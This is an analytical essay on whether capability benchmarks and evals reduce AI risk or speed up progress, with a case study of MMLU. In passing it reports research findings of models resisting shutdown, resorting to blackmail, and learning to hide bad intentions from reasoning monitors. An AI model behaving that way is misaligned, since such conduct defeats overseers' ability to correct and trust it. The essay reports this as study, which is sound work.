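Better measurement reduces risk only if somebody acts differently because of it, and Nate Soares doubted that anybody would. Most respondents to Cotra's survey leaned towards the funding, but Soares was torn. He saw a good chance that evals (evaluations, including benchmarks and one-off tests for dangerous abilities) would give people a false sense of security, that they would fail to measure the real issues, and that even if they succeeded, "there wouldn't really be anything to do about it."

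These claims don't depend on one another. Evals that give a false sense of security do harm even if they don't speed up AI. Better evals could fix the problem of measuring the wrong things, but they won't help if nobody has a workable response to a bad result.

### False security and the wrong measurements

An eval can show that a model has a capability, but it is much harder to show that a model lacks one, because a better prompt or agent program might have succeeded where the tested one failed. Yet companies also use evals to argue that their models are safe. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes two premises on which these arguments often rest. One is that a model that doesn't show a capability in testing probably can't use it to cause harm. The other is that evaluators will see precursors of a dangerous capability before the capability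 itself appears. If either premise is false, a company can test a model carefully and still release it when it is dangerous.

A reassuring result can be much weaker evidence than an alarming one, as the forecasters' question about ARC Evals showed. People get a false sense of security when they treat the two as equally informative.

This worry applies most to tests for particular dangers, such as help with biological weapons, because companies use these tests to decide whether a model needs more protection. It applies less to benchmarks of ordinary work, where rising scores tend to alarm people. But Cotra hoped a low score on her benchmarks would reassure people who feared an imminent catastrophe, so those benchmarks carry some of the same risk.

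Soares didn't specify which issues evals would miss. Tests can fail to settle how large a risk is even when people agree on the danger, as with biological weapons. According to Anthropic (2026), its models know enough biology to pass most of its quick tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests isn't enough to show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, especially because more powerful models were available by the time the trial finished.

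### The argument from the missing plan

Soares expected developers to respond in one of two ways once AI systems became dangerous. They might carry on regardless, perhaps after training their models in a way that defeated the tools for inspecting them. Or they might realise how much trouble they were in, slow down drastically and look for another route to a good future, possibly by emulating human brains in software.

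Developers can unintentionally make their own monitoring tools unreliable. They can check a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions, but if they train the model until those signs disappear, it may only have learned to stop writing those intentions down. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 essay by the head of the think tank CeSIA, reports that Anthropic has repeatedly trained against its models' written reasoning by accident.

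Without a plan to act on a benchmark's results, there is no benefit to outweigh any acceleration it causes. Suppose a benchmark does harm *A* by speeding up AI and harm *F* by giving people a false sense of security. Let *p* be the chance that it leads people to do something useful that they wouldn't otherwise have done, and *B* the benefit if they do. The benchmark's net value is *pB* − *A* − *F*. If there is nothing useful to do, *pB* is zero, and the benchmark does net harm however small *A* is.

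But *p*, the chance of a useful response, doesn't have to be large. If the response is worth 200 extra days of preparation, and the benchmark takes away two days and gives no false security, the expected gain equals the loss when *p* is 1%. The argument therefore holds only if *p* is very close to zero or the response is worth very little. Soares claimed only a good chance that nothing could be done, which fits his answer of "No idea" better than a firm "Negative".

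His doubt also weakens Christiano's argument that acceleration might do no net harm, which depends on researchers and policymakers using a day later on better than they would use a day now. If they can't, each day lost to acceleration is a net loss unless slower progress later makes up the full day.

Soares accepted that people probably need to see what AI systems can do, and thought evals could help them set sensible limits on capabilities and check whether developers kept to them. But he didn't expect people to use evals that way. He would rather have put the effort into hard limits straight away, and into other approaches to AI that wouldn't try to compete with ever larger models.

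### Habryka's condition

Oliver Habryka was also torn, but he leaned in favour. His answer depended on how much research into advanced agents the money would fund or encourage. Funding a $5 million run to train leading language models on a large variety of games seemed bad to him, but he thought the programme was probably good if it funded smaller fine-tuning runs (further training of an existing model) costing less than about $1 million.

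The example of games fits his prediction that developers would improve agents through reinforcement learning. A large reinforcement learning run would directly produce a better agent, so Open Philanthropy's rule against projects whose main aim was a better agent addressed much of what he feared. The rule couldn't address research that others might fund once a benchmark existed. A limit on grant size can't either, because a cheap benchmark can attract far more money than it cost to build.

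Habryka's condition is about keeping *A* small and Soares's main doubt is about *p*, so the two positions are compatible. Someone who shares Soares's pessimism could still support a very small programme, because it would need only a very small chance of doing good to be worthwhile.

### The complaint that results have not moved policymakers

The fullest statement of the later complaint is *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an essay from early 2026 by an adviser to ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The adviser argues that outside testing makes sense only if the law stops companies from building or releasing dangerous systems. Apollo Research, which tests models for risks, had said its work assumes, among other things, laws that require outside audits and laws that require action after a worrying result. The adviser says neither kind of law exists and reports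 knowing of no model that an outside evaluation had blocked, delayed or restricted before release.

The essay also objects that evals let a company continue until an outsider shows that a particular model is dangerous. It argues that if experts can't agree whether a research programme might kill everyone, the company should have to show that it won't. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, says that it does not aim to designate any system as safe, so a good result on its tests would not be enough to show this.

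According to the essay, evals also draw people and money away from campaigning for the laws that would make them useful. The formula *pB* − *A* − *F* does not include this opportunity cost, and Cotra told her survey respondents to ignore it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who answered "Positive", still thought it about 50% likely that Cotra had something better to do with her time.

Habryka had become more critical by 2026. Much of the safety community's effort had gone into commitments that would take effect only when tests showed AI had reached certain capabilities. In a comment on Holden Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), which explains why Anthropic rewrote a policy of this kind, Habryka said the approach was dead: "There are no ifs, there are also no thens." He wanted people to campaign for rules that would slow AI down immediately. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, replied that he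 had seen even less political interest in such rules.

The head of CeSIA reports that 40 members of the US Congress, about 7%, have publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control over AI, a number that has doubled roughly every 5.5 months. Only one of 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI contained the word "takeover". These figures show that few people in politics talk about the danger. Many of the others may never have heard any test results, so their silence doesn't show that such results fail to persuade.

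Both advocacy groups use test results. ControlAI cites a report by Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour, on models resisting shutdown. It also cites Anthropic's finding that models sometimes resort to blackmail in experiments. CeSIA has used the blackmail study in most of its presentations to policymakers. Both results show dangerous behaviour rather than scores on a test of general ability. This fits the sceptical forecasters' statement that demonstrations of danger would persuade them more than ordinary progress would.

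Results that don't lead to rules can still attract investment. Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that until there is a firmer policy framework, striking capability results can boost the development of potentially unsafe models. This would raise *A* without raising *p*.

### Replies to the sceptics

One reply is that restricting dangerous AI requires measuring systems to find out which ones are dangerous. Commenters on the ControlAI essay add that legislators find it hard to pass a law when nobody knows how to carry it out, so evaluators who develop the methods now make such a law easier to pass later. They also dispute the claim that there are no relevant laws, and point to laws in the EU, California and New York.

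One of them compares this with American drug regulation. In 1962, after a public outcry over a disaster, Congress required drug makers to prove that their products worked, and it could build on earlier, weaker laws. That precedent is a good reason to prepare tests before there is much demand for them, but the disaster created the demand. Some restrictions, such as a limit on the computing power a company may use to train a model, need no capability tests, although someone still has to decide where to set the limit.

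Evals also help experts, who can act on the results without waiting for legislators. Researchers can use them to judge when models are good enough to help with safety research, or when a model has become so capable that an existing argument for its safety no longer holds. But capabilities researchers can use the same information.

If evals fail to influence policymakers, their design may be partly to blame. In the talk *Policy-Oriented AI Evaluations*, an evaluator from RAND, a research institute that advises governments, urges colleagues who want to influence policy to design and present their tests with policymakers in mind. Better presentation could raise *p*, but it wouldn't provide a plan for acting on the results.

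The most direct reply to Soares is to write a plan in advance and tie it to the test results. Anthropic's original 2023 policy called for stricter safeguards once a model exceeded a stated level of capability. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* argues that such policies make effective regulation easier, partly because they give governments information about what companies already do, but concedes that voluntary action isn't enough.

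Habryka's "no thens" is too strong, because Anthropic did act on its plan. In May 2025 it activated stronger protections against the use of its models for chemical and biological weapons, though it wasn't sure the models had passed the threshold. Karnofsky believes those protections would have been easier to get around without something very much like that plan.

The plan worked much less well for greater dangers. The higher levels seemed to require protecting models from state-backed hackers, which Karnofsky thought Anthropic could not do in time without pausing development, potentially for years. The new policy of February 2026 dropped the implied promise to pause unilaterally. He also came to think the early case for such policies "overestimated how well capability evaluations would inform the world". He expects a long period in which a company can neither show that its models are safe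 nor convince others that they are dangerous, and in which a unilateral pause would look like a false alarm.

Burdensome consequences also put pressure on the people who interpret the tests. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities, although he doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research centre on AI governance, says this incentive could give a misleading picture of the risk. A plan based on thresholds can therefore create the false security that Soares feared, and the danger grows as the consequences of crossing a threshold become more burdensome.

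Karnofsky and Soares also seem to want different things from a plan. Karnofsky rejects the view that disaster is almost certain unless safety measures become far better than anyone is on track to make them. If he is right, each extra safeguard lowers the risk a little, and a test that prompts one has some value. Soares thought that surviving might require abandoning the current approach to AI. If so, a better filter against misuse does almost nothing to solve the main problem, and *B* is tiny for most of what companies have done in response to tests.

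### What evidence would decide between them

The most useful evidence would be about *p*. A law that merely mentions evals would be weak evidence. It would be stronger evidence if a government or company made a significant sacrifice that it would not have made without an eval result. If evals kept producing alarming results and nobody made such sacrifices, Soares's position would become much more convincing.

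Researchers could test persuasion more directly by briefing some legislative staff with benchmark scores, others with demonstrations of dangerous behaviour and others with warnings from experts, then comparing what the staff did over the following months. But the effects might be small. The CeSIA essay cites a study in which ten-minute doorstep conversations shifted attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations. Detecting a difference of that size takes about 2,450 people in each group (with 80% power at the 5% significance level). According to the same essay, roughly 100 to 1,000 policymakers will decide how seriously governments take AI risk, so an experiment on them could detect only much larger effects.

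Researchers could measure false security by checking how often a model that evaluators had judged incapable of a dangerous task later turned out to be able to do it. A high rate would support Soares even if governments responded well to alarming results, because many dangerous models would never produce such results.

His deeper disagreement with Karnofsky is harder to test, because even a long record of useful safeguards on today's models would not show whether similar safeguards could control a system much more capable than people.

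## How a published benchmark can speed up capability progress

How much a benchmark speeds up AI progress depends on how developers use it and what they would have used instead. A published benchmark can affect the pace of progress in at least seven ways, some of which work even if no developer tries to score higher on it.

### A score to optimise during development

A benchmark can help a team decide which of a model's weaknesses to work on next. Suppose the model gets 70% of the algebra questions right but only 30% of the geometry questions. The team can look for common mistakes in the wrong answers, train the model on material that addresses them and run the test again. Without the benchmark, the team might take months to notice the weakness, and would then have no good way to tell whether further training had fixed it.

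In an early example from the 1980s, DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded a standard and efficient test for systems that turn speech into text. *More than Marketing* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) recounts that researchers had previously depended on infrequent evaluations. The new test let them hill-climb, which means making a change and keeping it if the score goes up.

The effect is weaker when a developer already knows its model's flaws from customer complaints or its own tests. In 2023, Christiano also thought that language models had improved mainly by becoming larger and more efficient, and that this hadn't required a detailed understanding of their strengths and weaknesses. His argument is less convincing now. Since OpenAI's o1 in 2024, developers have increasingly trained models on tasks that a program can score, so knowing exactly which tasks a model fails is more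 useful to them.

### Training data and environments

Some benchmarks, such as MATH, supply solved examples that developers can train models on. Agent benchmarks supply tasks, an environment and a scoring program, which reinforcement learning also needs. A developer could train on the test tasks, which would ruin them as a test, or write new tasks for the same environment. One simulated website can support hundreds of tasks.

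Large developers can get such material elsewhere. For a newsletter post published by Epoch AI in early 2026, Barber and Denain gathered answers from 18 people at AI developers and at firms that build training environments for them. Several put the usual price at $200 to $2,000 per task. At those prices, commissioning 812 tasks, the number in WebArena, would cost roughly $160,000 to $1.6 million. Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on training environments in a year, so free tasks would save it less than 0.2% of that. Free tasks would be much more useful to a university group or a small company.

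The difficulty of the tasks matters too. Common reinforcement learning methods compare several attempts at the same task, so a model learns nothing if every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds. A model that solves a task 2% of the time has about a 73% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts (1 − 0.98⁶⁴), but if it solves the task only 0.1% of the time, the chance falls to about 6%. A benchmark is therefore poor training material while it is far beyond current models, and again once they have saturated it.

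A benchmark that stays informative for longer may also be better for training, which is an awkward problem for benchmark designers. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a mix of easy and hard tasks, so that some of the harder ones come within a model's reach as it improves. Open Philanthropy wanted benchmarks whose scores would climb smoothly, which also calls for a mix of difficulties.

Builders can limit this use by keeping the tasks and environment private. A small benchmark is also less useful for training if it covers only a small part of the ability it measures, because a model that learns its tasks may still do badly on other tasks that need the same ability.

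### Comparing architectures and training methods

Researchers also use benchmarks to choose between methods. If a reliable test lets a team abandon a bad idea after a day instead of a week, the team can try more ideas in a year, provided it has the computing power to run them.

The test has to be precise enough to detect the improvement. Suppose two models each get about half the questions right on a benchmark with 500 questions. By the usual 95% standard, a difference of less than about 6 percentage points could easily be chance. With 5,000 questions, the margin is about 2 points. Comparing the models question by question can narrow both margins. Many useful improvements raise scores by only a point or two, so a team that relied on the smaller test would miss them or mistake chance differences for improvements.

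Teams usually try new methods on small models first. If all small models score near zero on a benchmark, it can't show which method is best, even if it separates large models well. A test of long professional tasks may also be slow and expensive to run. The realistic agent benchmarks that Cotra wanted were therefore less useful for comparing new methods than a large multiple-choice exam, at least until small models could do some of the tasks.

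### Rivalry through leaderboards and announcements

A developer can use a private test to improve its models, but only a public score lets customers see that a rival is ahead. A public gap can lead the developer to assign more people to improving the measured ability or to release a model sooner.

A published benchmark can also lead a company to waste effort on improving its ranking. Chatbot Arena is a website where people ask a question, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site let some companies test many variants in private and publish only the best result. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta tested 27 private variants there before releasing its Llama 4 models.

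A company can move up the ranking without improving its models by testing several variants and publishing only the highest score. If 27 variants are equally good and their scores differ only by independent, normally distributed errors, the highest score will on average be about two standard errors above the variants' true quality.

Singh and colleagues also trained models with different shares of data from the site. As the share rose from zero to 70%, the win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. They interpret this as overfitting, meaning the models had adapted to this kind of test rather than become better in general. If they are right, some leaderboard work doesn't speed up AI progress and may even slow it down, because the same people could have been improving the models in general.

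Some of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. The study covers only this site, where the questions keep changing, and it can't show whether the competition also led companies to make real improvements sooner than they otherwise would have.

### Proof of commercial use

Skeptics convinced by a benchmark may go on to fund AI, as a participant points out in the forum thread *Could someone who thinks capabilities benchmarks are safety work explain the basic idea to me?* This is especially true of tests of realistic work. A high score in competition mathematics impresses people, but it is harder to connect to a product than a high score in bookkeeping.

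Funding can speed up progress on abilities that the benchmark doesn't measure. A company that raises money because of its bookkeeping agent can spend it on a larger general model.

Investors also have other evidence, such as sales and user numbers, and sometimes they invest with very little evidence. Christiano notes that tools for building agents, such as LangChain and AutoGPT, became popular before they worked in practice. That kind of popularity doesn't depend on a careful benchmark. The sums invested are also much larger now. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI will spend around $19 billion on computing power for research and development in 2026, roughly double its 2025 figure. A benchmark would have to attract a very large investment to change that total noticeably.

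A realistic benchmark can also discourage investment. If demonstrations have impressed investors but a benchmark then shows that agents fail at most office tasks, some may decide to wait. So the effect on investment depends on whether investors had underestimated or overestimated agents.

### Baseline systems

If a benchmark's builders publish the code for the agent behind their baseline results, and it is better than existing agents, other people can use it or copy its design. This is the most direct of the seven ways, because the builders have improved an AI system themselves.

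Christiano expected such agents to be only small improvements on existing designs. He also thought capabilities researchers would already be looking for the same improvements, in which case publication saves them a little time at most. The effect would be larger if the builders had found something others had missed.

Builders can also publish scores without publishing the agent. In 2023, ARC Evals described some of its tests of GPT-4 and Claude but left out the transcripts and the details of its agents. Without those details, outsiders can't tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or a badly designed agent. Christiano thought the team should eventually share considerably more.

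### People who move to capability work

Someone who has built a benchmark knows how to write tasks that models find difficult but not impossible, and how to score them without leaving a way to cheat. Developers need those skills to make training environments. One researcher told Barber and Denain that the people best at this are probably "the people who create benchmarks that actually get used." Building a benchmark also gives people practice in managing the experts who write tasks and checking the quality of their work. Another interviewee said that both were hard, though finding the experts was fairly easy.

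If a graduate student helps build a benchmark and then joins an AI company, the project has sped up AI only to the extent that it made the student more useful there or more likely to take the job. A student who was already going to work on training environments might have learned the same things in a few months at the company. The skills are also useful to organisations that test models for danger, so some students will work for them instead.

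### Estimating the counterfactual effect

What developers would have used in place of a benchmark is easy to leave out of an estimate. A simple formula includes it:

acceleration = *T* × *S* × *P*

*T* is the time the benchmark would save in developing the ability it measures if developers had no other comparable target. *S* is the share of overall AI progress that depends on that ability. *P* is the probability that no comparable target would have existed without the benchmark.

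Suppose a benchmark for agents that do office work would bring that ability forward by 60 days if no similar benchmark existed. If 10% of overall progress depends on that ability, and there is a 20% chance that no similar benchmark would have existed, then with these invented numbers the benchmark would speed up overall progress by an expected 60 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 1.2 days.

Halving any one of the three factors halves the result, but people may be much less certain about one factor than about the other two. The table, which again uses invented numbers, varies one factor at a time and keeps the other two at their central values.

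| Factor | Central value | Plausible range | Resulting acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| *T*, time saved | 60 days | 30 to 120 days | 0.6 to 2.4 days |
| *S*, share of progress | 10% | 5% to 20% | 0.6 to 2.4 days |
| *P*, no comparable target | 20% | 2% to 80% | 0.12 to 4.8 days |

*P* matters most here because its range spans a factor of 40, while the other ranges span a factor of four. It probably matters most in many real cases too. *P* can be close to zero for an ability with dozens of good tests and close to one for an ability that nobody has managed to build a good test for. Benchmark builders can't easily find out which case applies, because AI companies don't publish lists of their private tests.

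*S* depends on which ability the benchmark measures. It might be close to one for machine-learning research, which the forum thread's opening question was about, because AI that was better at such research could speed up progress on every other ability. If a different ability from the one measured is holding up overall progress, *S* could be close to zero, because saving time on the measured ability wouldn't bring powerful AI any nearer.

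The formula also treats a comparable target as something that either appears or doesn't. The target might instead appear later, in which case the delay limits *T*. The formula leaves out anything that speeds up abilities the benchmark doesn't measure, such as new investment or a better general-purpose agent. Those effects have to be estimated separately and added.

A group of builders can also draw the wrong conclusion from a low *P*. Suppose seven other teams each have an independent 20% chance of building a comparable test. The chance that none of them does is 0.8⁷, or about 21%, so each team can correctly say that its own benchmark adds only about 1.3 days. But if all eight teams agreed not to build one, they would avoid the full six days. A funder that supports several similar benchmarks should therefore estimate their combined effect. An agreement among safety researchers would achieve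 much less, though, if capabilities researchers built the test anyway.

### What a new benchmark replaces

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician who works on risks from advanced AI, defended benchmarks in an online discussion of Open Philanthropy's grants. He accepted that a benchmark might speed up research by giving people something to aim at, but he expected a new one mostly to replace other targets that were about as good. He thought it would more often give people trying to understand what was happening in AI something they wouldn't otherwise have had.

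*P* in the formula differs for developers and observers. Suppose that, without the benchmark, there is a 20% chance that developers would have lacked a comparable target and an 80% chance that observers would have lacked comparable information. If the benchmark's harm and benefit would be equal in a world with no other tests, its expected benefit is four times its expected harm. These numbers are also invented, but they show how a benchmark's expected benefit can exceed its expected harm even if acceleration is as harmful as critics say.

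The main reason to expect such a difference is that developers already have private tests. A participant in the forum thread suggests that AI companies have plenty of internal benchmarks, so a public one mainly helps everyone else follow their progress. Another says that a lack of benchmarks isn't what holds capabilities back.

Barber and Denain's interviews support this to some extent. Developers buy scored tasks from outside firms and increasingly make their own, partly to keep their training priorities confidential. They can work on improving their scores on these tasks for as long as they like, and the public never sees the results. But the interviews can't show how long a developer would take to replace a particular public benchmark, or how good the replacement would be. Some of the interviewees also sell training environments, so they have a reason to describe demand as strong.

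Cotton-Barratt's argument is weakest when no test of the ability exists, even in private. A new benchmark is valuable to observers because there is no other test, but for the same reason it gives developers a target they didn't have. This may have been true of realistic agent benchmarks in 2023, when there were few tests of agents. The private market for training tasks was also less developed then, since the current wave of reinforcement learning on scored tasks began with o1. The argument is therefore more convincing for a new coding benchmark in 2026 than for the first good test of office work in 2023.

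The argument that private tests can replace a public benchmark applies better to large companies than to other developers. A university group or an open-source project may have no private tests, so a good public benchmark could be its first usable target. Private tests also can't replace a public benchmark as a source of rivalry, because customers never see the scores. Only another well-known public test could create that rivalry.

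The benefit to observers can disappear too, because another benchmark tells them little if several public ones already measure the ability well.

Cotton-Barratt made his argument tentatively. He thought the danger of giving developers a target might grow as AI gets closer to having a major impact, and he suspected that most benchmarks of this kind are underwhelming. A poor benchmark that nobody uses doesn't speed up capability progress, but the funder has still paid for something that doesn't inform anyone.

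## MMLU and its adoption by AI developers

If any benchmark built by safety researchers sped up AI capabilities, MMLU is a good candidate because it was so widely used. People had downloaded it more than 100 million times by July 2024, and from late 2021 the largest developers routinely reported MMLU scores when they announced language models.

### Why its authors built it

Hendrycks was a doctoral student at UC Berkeley in 2020. According to the list of papers on the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Research* page, his research subjects that year included image classifiers that fail on unfamiliar pictures and a test, released in August, of whether language models share people's moral judgements. Four of his six MMLU co-authors (Collin Burns, Steven Basart, Dawn Song and Jacob Steinhardt) had worked on the ethics test with him. The other two were Andy Zou and Mantas Mazeika.

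Hendrycks said in a 2024 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, *GELU, MMLU, & X-Risk Defense in Depth, with the Great Dan Hendrycks*, that MMLU grew out of that ethics test. Models had started to do reasonably well on everyday moral questions, so he looked for harder ones and thought of tort and criminal law. He collected many legal questions, found that models struggled with them, and decided to add almost any other exam that people give each other. "Basically we copy and pasted lots of data for a month," he said.

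The test began as a by-product of safety work, but when Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced it in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), they made no argument about catastrophic risk or about informing governments. They complained that models learned from all of Wikipedia and thousands of books, while existing tests covered almost none of the specialised knowledge in those sources. Top models had also beaten people on GLUE, a set of language tasks from 2018, within a year of its release, and had roughly matched them on its harder successor about a year after that came out. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted a broader test that would reveal what models didn't know.

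MMLU's creators wanted people to aim for high scores on it, and expected it to be "an enduring and informative goalpost." They mentioned safety mainly as a reason to improve scores on parts of the test. Models did badly on professional law and moral scenarios, which the creators considered crucial for aligning future systems with human values, so they wrote that "future research should especially aim to increase accuracy on these tasks." Two years later, Hendrycks and Mazeika, who were both among the creators, advised safety researchers to leave raising accuracy to others.

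Hendrycks has since given a different motive for evaluations. In AI2050's *Community Perspective*, a profile by a research fellowship programme, he says they are needed to know when an AI system is capable of dangerous behavior, so that people can prepare. He was talking about tests for things like help with bioweapons, and it would be a mistake to assume the same motive for MMLU. His closest remark in the podcast is a complaint that academics used to be punished for saying models had common sense, which he thinks is one reason ChatGPT surprised the world.

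Hendrycks doesn't seem to regret building MMLU. When the interviewer asked about a benchmark maker's responsibility for where the field goes, he said he wouldn't want developers to improve on some tests, and gave virology as an example. He thought people had paid little attention to the ethics of benchmarks because chatbots weren't capable of much harm. He was also about to announce a harder successor to MMLU, which suggests he didn't think the original was a mistake.

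### What the test contains

MMLU has 15,908 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional medicine. Students collected the questions by hand from free online sources, including practice questions for the US medical licensing exam and the Graduate Record Examination, a test for admission to graduate school. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%.

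In one high school mathematics question, the test-taker must count the numbers in the list 25, 26, ..., 100. The options are (A) 75, (B) 76, (C) 22 and (D) 23. The answer is B, because the numbers at both ends count.

To test GPT-3, Hendrycks and colleagues placed up to five solved examples before each question and checked which of the four answer letters the model gave the highest probability. This takes very little compute and no essay grading, since the model produces a single letter. The main test set has 14,079 questions, so a gap of a little over one percentage point between two models is unlikely to be chance.

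The largest version of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), scored 43.9%. Versions with up to 13 billion parameters scored about 25%, no better than guessing. The largest version's scores varied widely by subject, with 69% on US foreign policy and 26% on college chemistry. It also assigned 97.5% confidence to the answer that human body cells contain 23 chromosomes, when they contain 23 pairs.

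People recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, scored 34.5% on MMLU. "Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding," the paper that introduced the benchmark, estimates that experts would score 89.8%. The estimate combines 95th-percentile scores on the underlying exams, such as about 87% for medical licensing, with educated guesses where no such score existed. It isn't based on experts taking MMLU itself. No single person would come close to 89.8% across all 57 subjects.

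According to Hendrycks, language researchers disliked MMLU at first because they worried it would push developers towards models that memorised everything online instead of learning English better. These critics assumed that a benchmark influences what developers build.

### From 43.9% to saturation

Developers' own reports show how quickly scores rose. The GPT-3 figure in the table is the exception, since the benchmark's builders measured it themselves.

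| Model | Developer | Date of result | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | September 2020 | 43.9% |
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2021 | 60.0% |
| Chinchilla | DeepMind | March 2022 | 67.5% |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 86.4% |
| Gemini Ultra | Google | December 2023 | 90.0% |

Smaller companies did the same. For example, the French developer Mistral AI cited both MMLU and MATH in *Mixtral of Experts* (2024), its report on a model that anyone could download.

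Google's 90% came from taking the most common of the 32 sampled answers when enough of them agreed. With the usual five examples and a single answer, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7% in the same report, below GPT-4's score. Google led its announcement with the higher number, which allowed it to claim that Gemini Ultra was the first model to outperform human experts on MMLU. The expert score it beat was the 89.8% estimate, which included guesses.

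Progress then stalled for a while. In mid-2024 the best models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all scored about 88%. Hendrycks said that September that this was because nobody had yet trained a model with much more computing power than GPT-4, and he expected a model ten times larger to score about 90%. OpenAI's o1, released the same month, scored above 90% after being trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI hasn't published how much computing power this took, so o1 doesn't refute his explanation, but it suggests that a larger model wasn't the only way to raise scores.

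By then, the test also contained enough errors that a model that knew everything would lose several points. A team led by Aryo Pradipta Gema checked 5,700 questions by hand in 2024 and estimated that 6.5% of all the test's questions contained an error. In virology the figure was 57%, and the answer key was wrong for a third of the questions.

Harder tests had started to appear. MMLU-Pro, from June 2024, has about 12,000 questions that require more reasoning than MMLU's, but top models already score around 91% on it, according to Codesota's web page *Humanity's Last Exam*. GPQA has only about 500 questions, all on graduate-level science and hard to answer by searching the web. Hendrycks thought 500 questions too few to compare models well.

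### Whether developers trained towards it

The researchers who created MMLU were the first to train a model towards it. They trained a small language model on about 2,000 extra law questions they had collected, and it scored 32.8% on professional law. Also training it on 1.6 million summaries of legal cases raised the score to only 36.1%. They concluded that, for the models of the time, training on more text about a subject might not be enough to raise their scores much.

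However, another result in the MMLU paper shows that even in 2020, the right training could make up for a great deal of size. UnifiedQA, which its developers had trained on several older question-and-answer datasets, scored 48.9%, beating the largest GPT-3, which had about 16 times as many parameters.

Developers later connected their MMLU scores to their choice of data. When Meta released its first LLaMA models in February 2023, the largest scored a few points below Chinchilla on MMLU. Meta's researchers suggested this might be because they had used only 177 gigabytes of books and academic papers, while rival developers had used up to two terabytes of books. An explanation like this gives a developer a reason to collect more of that data for its next model. In 2024, researchers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, released a collection of web pages filtered for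 educational value. They reported that a small model trained on it scored 37% on MMLU instead of 33%, and offered this as a reason to use the collection.

This is the clearest evidence that MMLU affected how people built models, but it doesn't show that they would have chosen differently without it. The filtered pages raised scores even more on ARC, an older set of school science questions. Developers could also have suspected without any benchmark that textbooks are better training material than advertisements.

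Hendrycks said that certain labs "really try and optimize these numbers" and may train on similar questions, though he thought they tended to get caught and that the leading labs mostly behaved. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) gives more reason for suspicion. It counts 13.8% of MMLU questions, and 66.7% in the worst subject, as contaminated, meaning that models may have seen them before the test. It also reports that six leading models showed signs of having memorised 72.5% of the questions, far more than chance would produce.

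Hendrycks responded to this sort of claim by saying that if models had memorised the answers, he would expect higher scores and less difficulty with hard subjects. Yet professional law was still hard for models in 2024, as it had been two years earlier. This is a good argument against wholesale memorisation, but it doesn't rule out a boost of a few points. Suppose a model gets 80% of the uncontaminated questions right and every one of the contaminated 13.8%. Its overall score would be 82.8%, which is 2.8 points too high. If the 72.5% figure reflects real memorisation of answers, the boost could be larger.

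MMLU's questions came from free websites, so a developer that copied most of the web would have picked up many of them even if MMLU had never existed. Contamination, the presence of test questions in training data, therefore doesn't show that anyone was trying to cheat. It is also weak evidence that MMLU sped up AI capabilities, because memorising the answers doesn't make a model more capable.

### Whether scaling would have raised the score anyway

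The 2020 MMLU paper said it was unclear whether larger models alone would "solve the test". Four years later, Hendrycks was much more confident that computing power and data explained most of the progress. He said his group had plotted the benchmark performance of openly available models against the computing power used to train them and found a correlation of roughly 95%. Differences in how developers had trained the models seemed to matter little.

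Chinchilla supports him to some extent. DeepMind trained it with about the same computing power as Gopher but made it a quarter of the size and gave it more than four times as much text. The team worked out this balance from how well models predicted the next word, without needing MMLU, and Chinchilla then scored more than seven points higher than Gopher on the benchmark.

The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, though. It shows that models trained with more computing power score higher, but it wouldn't reveal a benefit that all developers shared. Suppose MMLU had led every developer in 2022 to use more textbooks, and every model had gained five points. Scores would still rise with computing power in the same way. Hendrycks also names data as one of the two main causes of progress, and MMLU seems to have had some influence on the choice of data. The correlation doesn't explain why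 companies bought so much computing power either, and impressive scores may have contributed to that.

For the years when MMLU was most popular, a better reason to doubt that it had a large effect is that developers had other tests. When DeepMind introduced Gopher in December 2021, it reported results on 152 tasks, including 57 from MMLU and 62 from BIG-bench, a large collection that Google was organising with hundreds of outside contributors. So a broad alternative was in use within 15 months of MMLU's release. MMLU was hardest to replace in 2020 and 2021, when few developers were publishing scores on it. By the time all developers were competing on it, they could have used another benchmark instead.

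BIG-bench was an imperfect substitute for MMLU because it was large, awkward to run, and lacked MMLU's easily understood comparison with human experts. Without MMLU, developers might have kept using several weaker tests for another year or two. That could have slowed the choice of training data a little, but it probably would not have slowed the growth in computing power.

### The other ways it could have mattered

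MMLU deliberately supplied very little training material. "Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding" criticizes benchmarks that come with large banks of practice questions, since people learn a subject mostly by reading and listening. MMLU included only five worked examples per subject and 1,540 questions for adjusting a model's settings. The baseline results came from existing models, and the one attempt to build a better model, the law experiment, failed, so the work didn't give anyone a better system. The researchers spent a month copying exam questions from websites, which probably didn't teach them many skills that an AI company lacked, though the test did make them well known.

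The argument that MMLU increased rivalry between developers is harder to dismiss. Google chose to advertise the Gemini score that passed the expert estimate, which shows that a big company cared about being first to pass it. Gemini needed 32 attempts per question to reach that score, which suggests that some of the competitive effort went into how results were presented. Nobody has shown that Google trained or released the model sooner because of MMLU, and the success of ChatGPT had already given it a much stronger reason to hurry.

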